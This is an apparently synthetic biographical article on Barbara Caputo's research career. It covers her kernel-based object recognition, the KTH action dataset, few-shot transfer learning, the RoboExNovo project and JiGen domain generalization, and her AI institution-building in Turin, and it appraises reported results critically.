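# Barbara Caputo's career in artificial intelligence, from KTH and Idiap to Politecnico di Torino

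## Training at KTH and research at Idiap, 1998 to 2013

Barbara Caputo is an Italian computer scientist who works on computer vision (programs that interpret images and video) and on robots that learn from camera images. She has been a full professor at Politecnico di Torino, a technical university, since 2018. The dates and posts of her early career come mostly from her own *Curriculum Vitae di Barbara Caputo*, which is on the Italian Ministry of Defence's website and has entries up to 2025. Her research is easier to verify, since the papers are public and readers can check the main figures against the tables.

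### Recognising an image by comparison

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and image recognition means assigning that grid a label such as "mug" or "toy car". This is hard because the label should stay the same even though the numbers change when the object turns, the light shifts or something blocks the view. Researchers usually train a program called a classifier to do it. They give the program correctly labeled images, adjust its internal settings until its output matches the labels, and then measure how often it errs on images not used in training.

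Around 2000, image recognition programs usually worked on features rather than raw pixels. Features are summary measurements, such as a histogram of the colours in a picture, and people had to choose which ones to use. Caputo (2008) used vegetables to illustrate the difficulty of this choice in *Class Specific Object Recognition using Kernel Gibbs Distributions*. Colour identifies tomatoes but confuses carrots with pumpkins, while shape identifies pumpkins but confuses tomatoes with onions.

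A kernel method classifies an item by its similarity to stored examples, measured by a function called a kernel, which takes two items and returns a number. Many older classification algorithms use their data only through scalar products, a simple way of multiplying two lists of numbers, and a kernel can replace the scalar product. This has the effect of moving the data into a space with far more dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate classes that no straight line could separate in the original space. The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible margin on either side. Kernel methods were at the forefront of the field while Caputo trained. Neural networks with many layers displaced them from image recognition during the 2010s, so the results below are part of the subject's history.

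Transfer learning became one of Caputo's main subjects in Switzerland. It uses what a model has learned on one task to learn another from fewer examples, which is useful because labelling images takes time and money.

### From physics to a doctorate

Caputo earned a degree in physics from Sapienza University of Rome in 1998, with full marks and honours, and a postgraduate master's in biomedical signals and imaging there in 2000. She did her doctoral research at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany from 2000 to 2002, the Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute in San Francisco in 2002, and KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, in 2003 and 2004. KTH awarded her doctorate, and she stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher in 2005 and 2006.

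Two bibliographic records date Caputo's thesis, *A new kernel method for object recognition*, to 2004, while her CV dates the doctorate to 2005. The CV also lists her last doctoral position as ending in 2004 and her postdoctoral position as starting in 2005, so the thesis may simply have been printed in 2004 and the degree awarded in 2005.

The central idea of the thesis is recognisably a physicist's, and it is older than either date. Caputo, Hornegger and colleagues (2000) presented a first version, *A Spin Glass Model of a Markov Random Field*, at a workshop on kernel methods in Colorado in the year Caputo arrived in Erlangen.

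### The spin glass-Markov random field

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions. Physicists describe it with an energy function, which gives a number for each arrangement of the atoms by adding up the interactions between all pairs. The physicist John Hopfield turned this into a model of memory. If the interaction strengths are set correctly, a few chosen patterns become the arrangements of lowest energy, and in that sense the system stores them. The patterns must be orthogonal, meaning that their scalar products with each other are zero, and storage breaks down beyond about 0.14 patterns per atom.

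In *A Spin Glass Model of a Markov Random Field*, a 2006 journal article with the same title as the workshop paper, Caputo noticed that Hopfield's energy depends on the stored patterns only through scalar products, which a kernel can replace. She used generalised Gaussian kernels, which give 1 when two images are identical and fall towards 0 as the images become less similar. If the kernel falls steeply enough, any two different training images score almost 0 against each other, which gives the orthogonality that Hopfield's scheme requires. Every training image can then serve as a stored pattern, or prototype, without further selection.

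What remains is to turn energy into probability. A Markov random field does this by a standard rule from physics under which low-energy arrangements are the likely ones. For a new image $x$ and an object class $\Omega_k$ with $p_k$ stored prototypes $\tilde{x}^{(\mu)}$, the formula is

$$P(x\mid\Omega_k)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p_k}\left[K\left(x,\tilde{x}^{(\mu)}\right)\right]^2\right)$$

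where $K$ is the kernel and $N$ and $Z$ are scaling constants. The kernel has the form

$$K(x,y)=\exp\left(-\rho\sum_i\left|x_i^a-y_i^a\right|^b\right)$$

with $\rho$ setting how steeply similarity falls and $a$ and $b$ setting how the program measures the distance between two images. The program computes the probability for every class and returns the class with the highest one. Caputo assumed that all classes are equally common beforehand, and the ranking also takes $Z$ to be the same for each of them.

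Suppose a new picture scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 against three stored views of a mug, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 against three stored views of a toy car. Adding the scores would favour the car, by 1.5 to 1.3. Adding their squares gives 0.91 for the mug and 0.77 for the car, so the picture is classified as a mug. Squaring gives one close match more weight than several middling ones, which is sensible when the stored views show an object from all sides and only one or two of them can resemble the new picture.

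She claimed that her way of choosing the kernel was new. Users of support vector machines mostly picked one by trial and experience, whereas in her method the theory determines the family and the program can fit $\rho$, $a$ and $b$ to the training data. The drawback is that recognition requires comparing the new image with every stored one. In her tests, this took 0.02 seconds per view with 20 objects and 0.23 seconds with 100.

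### How well it worked

The tests used COIL-100, an image library from Columbia University with 72 pictures of each of 100 small objects on a turntable, one for every five degrees of rotation. On clean pictures the new model scored up to 99.84%, against 99.52% for a simple nearest-neighbour rule that compared histograms with the chi-squared distance. The difference is negligible, and the set-up made the task easier for both methods. Caputo trained on 36 views per object and tested on all 72, so the test must have included the training pictures.

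Damaged pictures show the differences between the methods more clearly, and robustness was the main aim of the thesis. In *Robust appearance-based object recognition using a fully connected Markov random field*, Caputo, Bouattour and Niemann (2002) reported more than 93% correct recognition with only 40% of the object visible. For similar occlusion tests in the 2006 article, Caputo cropped each picture to a window around its centre, leaving between 20% and 80% of the object in view. She noted that this is the ideal case, in which the program already knows where the object is. Recognition improved considerably when the training set also contained cropped views. She reported occlusion results only for her own model, so the article doesn't show how other methods performed on these tests. In the tests with random noise, her model beat both the chi-squared rule and a plain nearest-neighbour classifier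 at the lowest noise level. All three methods failed when the noise was heavy and present in every training picture.

The most telling experiment tested the effect of backgrounds. Caputo trained the model on 100 objects against a uniform background, then tested it on the same objects pasted into three real scenes. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 59% and 67%. Adding pictures with those scenes to the training set brought it back above 99%. She took the recovery as confirmation of robustness, but it shows robustness only to backgrounds already in the training data. The initial drop is an early example of a problem that occupied much of her later work, the failure of classifiers on pictures that differ from their training data.

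In San Francisco she extended the model to use two kinds of feature at once. Caputo and Dorkó (2002), in *How to Combine Color and Shape Information for 3D Object Recognition*, gave colour and shape a separate kernel each and added the two energies, instead of joining the measurements into one long list. They trained on 12 views per object from COIL-100 and tested on the other 60. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

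| Method | Colour only | Shape only | Both in one list | Both, separate kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared distance | 23.47 | 9.47 | 19.17 | – |
| Histogram intersection | 25.68 | 24.94 | 21.72 | – |
| Support vector machine | 19.78 | 25.3 | 18.38 | – |
| Spin glass-Markov random field | 20.10 | 6.28 | 8.43 | 3.55 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 5.92%. This is the difference in percentage points between the new method's error rate of 3.55% and the 9.47% of the best conventional method, which used shape alone. Much of the gain came from the spin glass model itself, which had already reduced the shape-only error to 6.28%; keeping colour and shape separate contributed the remaining 2.73 points. Caputo and Dorkó also wrote that their model gave the best result for every representation, but their own table shows that the support vector machine did slightly better on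 colour. These are small flaws. The important finding, visible in the third column, is that joining colour to shape in one list made recognition worse than using shape alone, for both the chi-squared rule and the spin glass model, and that separate kernels removed this penalty.

### Recognising human actions

*Recognizing Human Actions* (2004), by Schüldt, Laptev and Caputo, is the most enduring paper from these years and has little to do with spin glasses. It presents a way to identify what a person in a short video is doing. Caputo is the third of the three authors, and the paper does not list their individual contributions. According to its references, the method of detecting movement comes from earlier work by Ivan Laptev and Tony Lindeberg, while the kernel that compares two videos comes from a 2003 paper that Caputo co-wrote, so she probably worked on the classification.

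The method finds points in space and time where the motion changes abruptly, such as when a swinging leg reverses. It describes the area around each point by a set of derivatives, which measure how fast brightness changes across the picture and over time. The kernel then pairs each point in one clip with its best match in another and averages the scores, and a support vector machine classifies the clips. The program can adapt local points to the size of the figure and the movement of the camera, which gives them an advantage over measurements of the whole frame.

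To test it, the three researchers filmed 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, hand waving and hand clapping. Each person performed in four settings, which were outdoors, outdoors at a changing distance from the camera, outdoors in different clothes, and indoors. This produced 2,391 sequences of about four seconds each, filmed with a static camera against a plain background at a low resolution of 160 by 120 pixels. They believed it was the largest collection of its kind. They trained on eight people, tuned the settings on another eight and tested on the remaining nine, so that no one in the test had appeared in the training.

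Their method beat four alternatives, which combined two kinds of histogram with either a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour rule. The method correctly classified 97.9% of the boxing clips and 83.8% of the walking, but only 60.4% of the jogging, 59.7% of the clapping and 54.9% of the running. It labelled 38.9% of the running clips as jogging, and they remarked that one person's run may look much like another's jog. When the distance to the camera varied, the score for running fell to 16.7%.

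The mean over the six actions is 71.7%, which later researchers set out to beat. *Fitting, Comparison, and Alignment of Trajectories on Positive Semi-Definite Matrices* (2019) includes it as the 2004 entry in a comparison table. The footage stayed in use longer than the method because KTH put it online, free for non-commercial use, on its page *Recognition of human actions*. *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016) counts the footage among the earliest standard datasets in the field. By the time of *Video-based Human Action Recognition using Deep Learning* (2022), reviewers regarded its actions as simple and unrealistic, and many methods had reached very high scores on it. It is still used as a quick test for unusual hardware. For example, *High Speed Human Action Recognition using a Photonic Reservoir Computer* (2023) describes an experiment on the same six actions with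 a computer that works with light.

### The group at Idiap

In 2006 Caputo moved to the Idiap Research Institute in Martigny, Switzerland, an artificial intelligence research centre affiliated with EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Her CV lists the post as director of research in one place and senior researcher in another. That year she founded a group there with three postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students, which the CV calls both the Cognitive Systems Group and the Cognitive Vision Group. Idiap's list of her publications supports the starting date, since it includes institute reports numbered 2006 on melanoma recognition and on robots that must recognise a room after somebody has rearranged it.

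That pairing of medical images with robot vision lasted through the Idiap years. The CV lists a share of 2 million Swiss francs in DIRAC, a European project on rare sights and sounds, and 400,000 francs from the Hasler Foundation, a Swiss charity, for EMMA, a project on access to medical image collections. It also lists first places in ImageCLEF, an annual set of image-analysis contests, for medical annotation in 2007 and 2008 and for robot vision in 2009 and 2010. The robot-vision wins are weaker as independent evidence because Caputo also co-authored the overview papers on that contest in both years, which organisers normally write.

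Caputo used the thesis model once more, in the 2008 paper with the vegetables, where she gave each object class its own kernel. The group then turned to how a program can learn a new category from a few pictures.

### "Safety in numbers"

Caputo and Tommasi (2009) made a first attempt at this with a modified support vector machine in *The more you know, the less you learn*. Tommasi, Orabona and Caputo (2010) gave a fuller answer in *Safety in Numbers*, presented at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. The EMMA funding helped pay for the 2010 work.

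The journal version, *Learning Categories from Few Examples with Multi Model Knowledge Transfer* (Tommasi, Orabona and Caputo, 2014), explains the idea with the okapi, an animal that looks roughly like a horse with a zebra's legs and a giraffe's head. A person who knows those three animals can recognise an okapi after seeing one picture. If a program already has classifiers for horses, zebras, melons and apples, it should learn to recognise okapis from a few pictures by building on the horse and zebra classifiers and ignoring the fruit ones. Using the fruit classifiers could give worse results than learning from scratch, an effect that researchers call negative transfer.

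A linear classifier of this kind is a list of weights, $w$. Ordinary training looks for weights that fit the examples while staying small, and the demand for smallness guards against reading too much into a few pictures. Tommasi and colleagues changed what the weights must stay close to. In place of zero they put a mixture of the old classifiers $\hat{w}_j$:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2}\Big\|w-\sum_j\beta_j\hat{w}_j\Big\|^2+C\sum_i\ell\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big)$$

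The right-hand part penalizes errors on the new examples, where $\phi(x_i)$ is the features of image $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label and $C$ is the weight of the penalty. The left-hand part pulls the new classifier towards each old one in proportion to its factor $\beta_j$. If every $\beta_j$ is zero, the formula becomes ordinary training.

The result then depends on the factors, and the paper's method of choosing them went beyond earlier work. Tommasi and colleagues used the leave-one-out error, which is measured by training on all the examples but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each example. They minimised an upper bound on that error, in a form with a single best solution that a computer can find reliably. The same few images that train the classifier therefore also determine how much to borrow and from where, so the method needs no separate validation set and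 nobody has to specify that okapis resemble horses. An estimate from so few images is bound to be noisy, but when images are scarce there is little other evidence to use.

Earlier proposals for transfer between object categories had used slightly different set-ups, and nobody had compared them with each other. Tatiana Tommasi and colleagues compared them in the journal version and found that their own algorithm consistently performed better. They also extended the algorithm to cases where the old classifiers use different features from the new one. Tommasi is first author on both papers, and she and Caputo did most of the work at Idiap.

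### Prosthetic hands

The need to learn from few examples also arises with powered artificial hands. A wearer can control such a hand through surface electromyography, in which electrodes on the skin of the forearm pick up the electrical activity of the muscles. A classifier must infer the intended movement from those signals, and each new wearer must supply training examples by repeating movements, which is slow and tiring. Caputo's group worked on this problem within NinaPro, a project on adaptive hand prostheses that ran from 2011 to 2015. According to her CV, the project's grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation was 400,000 francs.

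NinaPro first produced a dataset, described in *Building the NINAPRO Database* (Atzori, Gijsberts and colleagues, 2012). It contains muscle signals and hand positions recorded from 27 people making 52 movements of the fingers, hand and wrist. Caputo was one of the paper's nine authors. All 27 participants had both hands intact, so researchers could use the recordings to test which methods tell the movements apart, but not how well those methods would work for amputees. Studies with amputees followed, including two from 2014 that Caputo co-authored.

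In *On the Challenge of Classifying 52 Hand Movements from Surface Electromyography* (2012), Kuzborskij, Gijsberts and Caputo used the new database to compare ways of summarising the signal and ways of classifying it. Very simple summaries, such as the average strength of the signal, did about as well as a wavelet transform that takes far more computing. The simple summaries are therefore better suited to a battery-powered device inside an artificial arm. Among the classifiers, only the support vector machine was the best or close to it with every kind of summary.

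The database is public. *Characterization of a Benchmark Database for Myoelectric Movement Classification* (Atzori, Gijsberts and colleagues, 2015), with Caputo as last author, proposed it as a common benchmark for hand prostheses. By then she had left Idiap for Sapienza, where she became an associate professor in 2013.

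## The Rome professorship and the ERC project on robot learning, 2013 to 2021

Caputo returned to Italy in March 2013, when Sapienza's department of computer, control and management engineering made her an associate professor. It hired her by direct call (*chiamata diretta*), a procedure that lets an Italian university appoint a professor, often from abroad, without the usual competition. The VANDAL Laboratory website lists the post as "MIUR Associate Professor", using the research ministry's initials. IWEC wrote in a biography for its 2023 conference that the call was "due to clear fame", a literal translation of the Italian phrase for an eminent reputation. *Curriculum Vitae di Barbara Caputo* lists the direct call but does not give this reason.

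At Sapienza she started a visual learning group within ALCOR, a robotics laboratory that had long worked on rescue robots. The group was the forerunner of today's VANDAL laboratory. The following year she applied for the grant that paid for most of her research until 2021.

### The grant and its two hosts

The European Research Council (ERC) awards Starting Grants competitively to early-career researchers, usually for five years. In *La donna che parla con i robot* (2015), Sapienza Università di Roma's press release on her award, Caputo said that she was seven months pregnant with her second child when the 2014 call opened and that the deadline fell a few weeks after her due date. The news agency ANSA reported 375 winners from more than 3,000 applicants, in an article that the university reprinted with the release.

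Her CV calls her "la prima italiana" to win an ERC award in computer vision, which may mean the first Italian or the first Italian woman. Sapienza's press release reports the award but does not include her claim, and IIT OpenTalk's *Who are the four new ERC winners* confirms only that she held a Starting Grant.

The project was called RoboExNovo, short for "Robots learning about objects from externalized knowledge sources". Her proposal, which is on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, starts from the fact that a robot could act only on objects it had been trained to recognise. Before a robot could load a dishwasher, somebody had to program in what dishes look like, how to hold a glass without breaking it and where each thing goes. The robot could still fail with a new coffee cup or a pan with a missing handle. Robots learned about unfamiliar objects by practising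 with them, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. People also learn from books and pictures about things they have never touched, and Caputo wanted robots to learn from the Web in the same way. She told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that she looks things up on Google when she doesn't know them, and had wondered why a robot shouldn't.

The European Union paid the project's full cost of 1,496,277 euros. When Sapienza Università di Roma announced the award, it expected the work to take five years in its ALCOR laboratory. The project began on 1 June 2015, but most of the money went to the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), a research foundation in Genoa. CORDIS gives a Genoa address for the host. A copy of the Commission's data, Opendata, web and dolomites' *Robots learning about objects from externalized knowledge sources*, lists IIT as coordinator with 1,084,873 euros and Sapienza as participant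 with 411,404. Sapienza's *Report Progetti H2020 Sapienza (WP 2014-2019)* (2020) gives the same sum for the university and lists its role as "Beneficiary" rather than "Coordinator".

These records don't date the move, but the grant probably moved with Caputo when she joined IIT in 2017. The division of the money roughly fits that date. If the grant was spent evenly over five years, Sapienza's share would have lasted about sixteen months, until the autumn of 2016.

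The project also ran a year longer than planned. Its end date is 31 May 2020 in Up2Europe's *Robots learning about objects from externalized knowledge sources (RoboExNovo)*, a copy of an earlier record, but 31 May 2021 in the later data. Sapienza's list, with figures up to 31 July 2020, already gives a duration of 72 months, so the extension was in place by then. None of these records gives a reason for it. Her CV still dates the project from 2015 to 2020.

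Caputo worked at IIT until 2021. Her CV lists her post there as research director in one place and senior researcher in another, and its entries for Idiap have the same inconsistency. An undated biography, KNect365's *Barbara Caputo*, describes her as a principal investigator who coordinated IIT's "newly founded" division on artificial intelligence. From 2018 she also held her chair in Turin, though Politecnico di Torino never hosted the grant. Her doctoral students, too, were spread across institutions. Massimiliano Mancini, for example, belonged to her IIT laboratory while working on his doctorate at Sapienza, which he received in 2020.

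### Why a Web photograph does not match what a robot sees

A robot that searches the Web for "cereal box" will mostly find colour photographs taken in good light, with the box facing the camera and filling the frame. But the robot may see the box from below, in a dim kitchen, half hidden behind a milk carton. Caputo's early tests with pasted-in backgrounds had already shown how much such changes matter. Researchers call a collection of images of one kind a domain, and the change from one kind to another a domain shift.

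The gap is wider for a robot with a depth sensor, which measures how far away each visible surface is. A colour photograph stores three numbers for every pixel, for red, green and blue, while a depth map stores a single distance. The lettering and pictures on a cereal box are the best clues in a photograph, but the depth map shows only a flat rectangle a little nearer than the wall. A network trained on photographs has learned to use colours and textures that a depth map doesn't contain.

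Caputo worked on the same problem in ALOOF, a smaller European project that ran from 2014 to 2017. Inria's *The ALOOF Project* (2015) describes the need for "a mechanism for translating" between a robot's own experience and what is on the Web.

Researchers commonly pose the problem in two ways. In domain adaptation, training can include unlabelled images of the new kind. Domain generalization is stricter because the model must work on kinds of images absent from its training data. It suits a household robot better, since nobody can collect pictures of every kitchen in advance.

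### Learning from jigsaw puzzles

*Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues, 2019), presented at the CVPR conference, describes JiGen, the project's best-documented result on domain generalization. Caputo was the fourth of the five authors, and Tatiana Tommasi, her collaborator from Idiap, was the last. A dog's head sits in the same place relative to its legs in a photograph, a painting and a cartoon, even though the colours and textures differ, so a network that also has to learn how the parts of a picture fit together may depend less on the style.

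JiGen cuts each training image into a three-by-three grid, shuffles the nine pieces and joins them into a new picture of the original size. Nine pieces can go in 362,880 orders. Carlucci and colleagues kept 30, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, so recovering the right order becomes an ordinary classification task with 30 possible answers. Earlier jigsaw methods passed each piece through its own branch of a specially built network. Because JiGen works on whole pictures, it can use almost any standard image network.

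The network makes two predictions, the category of the object and the number of the arrangement. It uses the same layers for both until the very last one, where the two tasks separate. Training looks for the settings that minimise the combined error, called the loss:

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_c,\theta_p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{S}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\mathcal{L}_c\big(h(x_j^i\mid\theta_f,\theta_c),\,y_j^i\big)+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\mathcal{L}_p\big(h(z_k^i\mid\theta_f,\theta_p),\,p_k^i\big)\right]$$

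Here $S$ is the number of domains in the training data. The first term compares the network's answer for an intact image $x$ with its true category $y$, and the second compares its answer for a reassembled image $z$ with the true arrangement number $p$. The settings $\theta_f$ belong to the shared layers, and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_p$ to the two final ones. A mistake on the puzzle therefore changes layers the object classifier also uses. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the puzzle counts.

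Both penalties are cross-entropy losses, which take the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for an intact picture of a dog, and the correct arrangement a probability of 0.1 for a shuffled one, the penalties are 0.22 and 2.30. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, a value used in some of the experiments, the total is 0.22 + 0.7 × 2.30 = 1.83, so at this point training adjusts the network mostly to improve on the puzzle.

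To keep the puzzle from interfering with object recognition, the researchers excluded shuffled pictures from the object loss, since naming an object in pieces would be needlessly hard, and included intact pictures in the jigsaw loss, with the correct order as one of the 30 answers. The mixture of shuffled and intact pictures also mattered, as object accuracy fell below 20% when they used only shuffled ones. After training, the program uses only the object classifier.

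### What the puzzle added

The main test used PACS, a set of images in seven categories and four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, then repeated this with each style left out in turn. They set $\alpha$ and the share of shuffled pictures using only images from the training styles, so the unseen style had no influence on those choices. The baseline was the same network trained on the same pooled images without the puzzle. They tried two standard networks, AlexNet and the newer ResNet-18, and averaged JiGen's results over three runs. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

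| Unseen style | AlexNet, baseline | AlexNet, JiGen | ResNet-18, baseline | ResNet-18, JiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 66.68 | 67.63 | 77.85 | 79.42 |
| Cartoons | 69.41 | 71.71 | 74.86 | 75.25 |
| Sketches | 60.02 | 65.18 | 67.74 | 71.35 |
| Photographs | 89.98 | 89.00 | 95.73 | 96.03 |
| Average | 71.52 | 73.38 | 79.05 | 80.51 |

The average gain is 1.86 percentage points with AlexNet and 1.46 with ResNet-18. Much of it comes from sketches, the style least like a photograph. Over the other three styles, the gain is about 0.75 points with either network. On two other datasets the gain is even smaller, from 72.66% to 73.19% on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and from 60.51% to 61.20% on Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects. Office-Home is closest to the robot's problem because one of its domains consists of product pictures from vendors'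 websites and another of pictures taken with an ordinary camera.

The abstract reports that JiGen outperforms previous methods, but the paper acknowledges that with ResNet-18 on PACS, JiGen came slightly behind D-SAM, an earlier method by D'Innocente and Caputo that had reached 80.72%. With AlexNet, the paper's own plain baseline scored 71.52%, better than every earlier method in the comparison, the best of which had 71.20%. Other groups' baselines with the same network on the same images scored as low as 65.27%. So how carefully a group trained its ordinary network could matter more than any of the special methods.

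Some of the supporting experiments are more favourable to the jigsaw idea. Training the network to tell how far a picture had been rotated, instead of to solve a jigsaw, raised the AlexNet baseline only to 72.13%. Varying the number of permitted jigsaw arrangements from 5 to 1,000 changed the accuracy by only about 1.5 points and nearly always left it above the baseline.

JiGen's largest improvement came in domain adaptation, an easier setting where unlabelled pictures of the target style are available during training. It reached up to 86.46% on PACS with ResNet-18, against 79.05% for the baseline and 85.30% for the best competing method. It's unclear how much of this the jigsaw contributed, because the researchers also added a term that rewards confident predictions on the target images and did not report its effect alone.

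### Later judgements

A year later, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for the field with seven datasets and nine algorithms, because inconsistent experiments had made fair comparison difficult. Plain training on the pooled images, essentially the baseline that JiGen was meant to improve on, matched the state of the art on every dataset when done carefully. In a later DomainBed comparison, reported in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), plain training scored 85.5% on PACS, while four specialised methods scored between 83.5% and 84.9%.

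*Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization* (2023) directly compared JiGen with plain training when few domains were available for the final task. The two were within one point of each other in all twelve results. JiGen was higher in five and lower in seven, about what one would expect if the puzzle made no difference. The set-up differed from the original, so this doesn't overturn the 2019 figures, but it suggests that the small gains don't carry over reliably.

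Since then the field has largely moved to models that learn from pictures and text together. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet, as the dominant model of this kind in domain generalization research. Caputo's choice of the Web as a source of visual knowledge has thus held up better than the puzzle. PACS, which another group created, is still in use, for instance in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025). But according to *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), the existing benchmarks have too few classes and images to test a model like CLIP properly.

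### Depth maps, new objects and the final report

Other papers from the project dealt more directly with robots. In *(DE)²CO: Deep Depth Colorization* (2018), Carlucci, Russo and Caputo worked on turning depth maps into colour images. A network trained on photographs takes three numbers per pixel and a depth map has only one, so the map must be converted before a robot can reuse the network. The colours need not look natural, as long as they present the shapes in a form the network can use. A 2020 paper by Loghmani, Robbiano and colleagues applied the idea of a self-made puzzle to paired colour and depth images, using rotation instead of the jigsaw.

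The group worked on open world recognition, in which a robot's program must detect that an object belongs to none of its known categories and then add a new category, ideally using pictures from the Web. Domain shift remained a difficulty, which Caputo and three colleagues addressed in *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition Under Shifting Visual Domains* (2021), published in the project's last year.

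The CORDIS publication list for the project has 42 papers, including six from CVPR, a substantial output for one grant. CORDIS's final report, *Robots learning about objects from externalized knowledge sources*, covers April 2019 to May 2021 and is more emphatic than the papers. It credits the project with "several breakthroughs", including the first algorithm to connect Web images with depth maps and the first way to create a robot's memory of an unknown object by searching the Web. It gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

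The report presents the jigsaw work as another first, a deep network that uses puzzles to help robots learn from the Web. The experiments in the 2019 paper used standard image collections and no robot, and the method improved domain generalization by between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. That is a useful result, but "breakthrough" is too strong a word for it, especially after the later comparisons.

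The report's best evidence for the original aim is a video in which R1, a humanoid robot, learns to recognise flowers from images it finds on the Web. The video shows that the steps can work together on a real machine, but it isn't enough to establish how often the robot was right or how it would do with the cups and pans in the proposal.

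## Building AI institutions at Politecnico di Torino since 2018

Caputo took up her chair in the Department of Control and Computer Engineering at Politecnico di Torino in 2018. Her staff page lists RoboExNovo among her projects there, although the university did not host the grant.

By the end of 2021 she was running a laboratory, a university-wide hub, the Turin unit of a European network and one branch of a national doctorate. Many researchers belong to several of these bodies, so adding up the head counts would count them more than once.

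### The VANDAL laboratory

VANDAL stands for Visual and Multimodal Applied Learning, where "multimodal" means combining different kinds of data, such as images and text. The laboratory grew out of a group that Caputo started in Rome in 2013 and that moved with her. *Curriculum Vitae di Barbara Caputo* lists six faculty members, one postdoctoral researcher and 19 doctoral students in the laboratory as of 2025.

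The theses she has supervised in Turin show how the research widened. Gabriele Berton worked on visual place recognition, in which a program works out where a photograph was taken by comparing it with pictures from known locations. Shyam Nandan Rai worked on open-set segmentation. A segmentation program assigns every pixel to a category such as "road" or "car", and the open-set version must also detect things that fit none of its categories. Gabriele Goletto studied video from wearable cameras.

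Some of the money came from fairly small industrial contracts. The CV lists 200,000 euros from Sony Semiconductor Europe and 100,000 each from Inxpect and the car designer Italdesign. The largest sum outside the research programmes was 1.2 million euros from the Italian prime minister's office for an "innovation project" from 2020 to 2024, which the CV doesn't describe further.

Caputo stopped directing VANDAL in 2022, according to her CV. An older profile on the VANDAL Laboratory website, where the latest course listed is from 2022/23, still describes her as head. Tatiana Tommasi, her collaborator since the Idiap years, now leads the laboratory. Politecnico di Torino's *Politecnico Among the Italian Centres of Excellence Selected by Google* (2026) identified Tommasi as head on 26 February 2026, without giving a starting date. It also announced that VANDAL would be one of four Italian centres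 to receive research funding through Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, but gave no amount.

### The university's AI hub

In 2020 the rector appointed Caputo founding director of AI-H@PoliTo, the university's artificial intelligence hub. Its members already work in other departments and, according to her CV, include every faculty member who works on the theory or applications of AI. The hub's home page lists its aims as connecting these researchers, training young ones and bringing machine learning into fields from energy and banking to manufacturing and fashion. The hub also offers companies help with research and technology transfer.

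An umbrella organization like the hub is hard to assess, because its members would probably have published the same papers without it. Its home page lists partnerships with Huawei and the Angel group, but these are agreements with the university as a whole. The hub's clearest result is its part in winning FAIR, the national research partnership. According to the CV, the hub supplied the scientific leadership and the necessary number of researchers. In December 2025, the website's page about the hub still ended with the words "under construction".

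### ELLIS and its Turin unit

The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) is a network that aims to keep top machine-learning research in Europe. It was modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has sites in several countries, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. IWEC describes Caputo as a co-founder who served on the board from 2019 to 2022. According to her CV, she was one of eight members of the first board.

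That board wrote the rules and issued the first calls for a fellowship scheme, research programmes, a doctoral and postdoctoral programme, and local units. According to the CV, ELLIS had 200 fellows, 30 units and 13 research programmes by the end of the board's term. ELLIS's *Unit Turin* supports the figure for units with a September 2020 news item on the opening of 30 units. The CV credits the board as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the work Caputo did herself. She has been an ELLIS Fellow since 2019, the year she joined the board that designed the fellowship scheme, so the title is weaker evidence of outside recognition than it would otherwise be.

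She also founded the Turin unit, which ELLIS dates to 1 September 2020. It works on "safe, secure and efficient sensing machines", meaning systems that act on what they perceive and learn from the results. According to her CV, the unit has five research groups from Politecnico di Torino, the LINKS Foundation and Collegio Carlo Alberto, while ELLIS lists only the first two.

ELLIS has since renewed the unit for five years. Politecnico di Torino's *Artificial intelligence is the focus of research at the "ELLIS Unit in Turin"*, an undated notice online by May 2026, reports that 25 units across Europe passed the evaluation, whose criteria included scientific quality, doctoral training and gender balance. If all 25 were among the original 30, renewal was likely but not automatic. In its first five years, the Turin unit supervised 18 ELLIS doctoral students and postdocs jointly with other European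 universities. It now also includes the University of Turin and the ISI Foundation. Tommasi is now its director, and a page on the AI-H@PoliTo website that still names Caputo is out of date.

### The national doctorate in AI

Caputo was part of the working group, led by the National Research Council (CNR), that designed Italy's national doctorate in artificial intelligence. The programme has five branches, each with its own area of application and lead university. Students receive common training in AI and then specialise. Politecnico di Torino leads the industry branch, which covers subjects such as robotics, car manufacturing and predicting when machines will need repair.

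When Politecnico di Torino (2020) announced the agreement on 3 August 2020, the first two intakes already had 194 scholarships. CNR co-financed half and the research ministry the other half. With the universities' contributions, total funding was more than 15 million euros, or at least 77,000 euros per scholarship. These figures cover all five branches, and the announcement doesn't include Turin's share.

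Caputo was the first coordinator of the industry branch, from 2021 to 2022 according to one part of her CV and from 2020 to 2022 according to another. Both start dates are reasonable, since the 2020 announcement named her as the person in charge and courses were due to begin in November 2021. She remained on the programme's academic board for the first four intakes, up to 2024/25.

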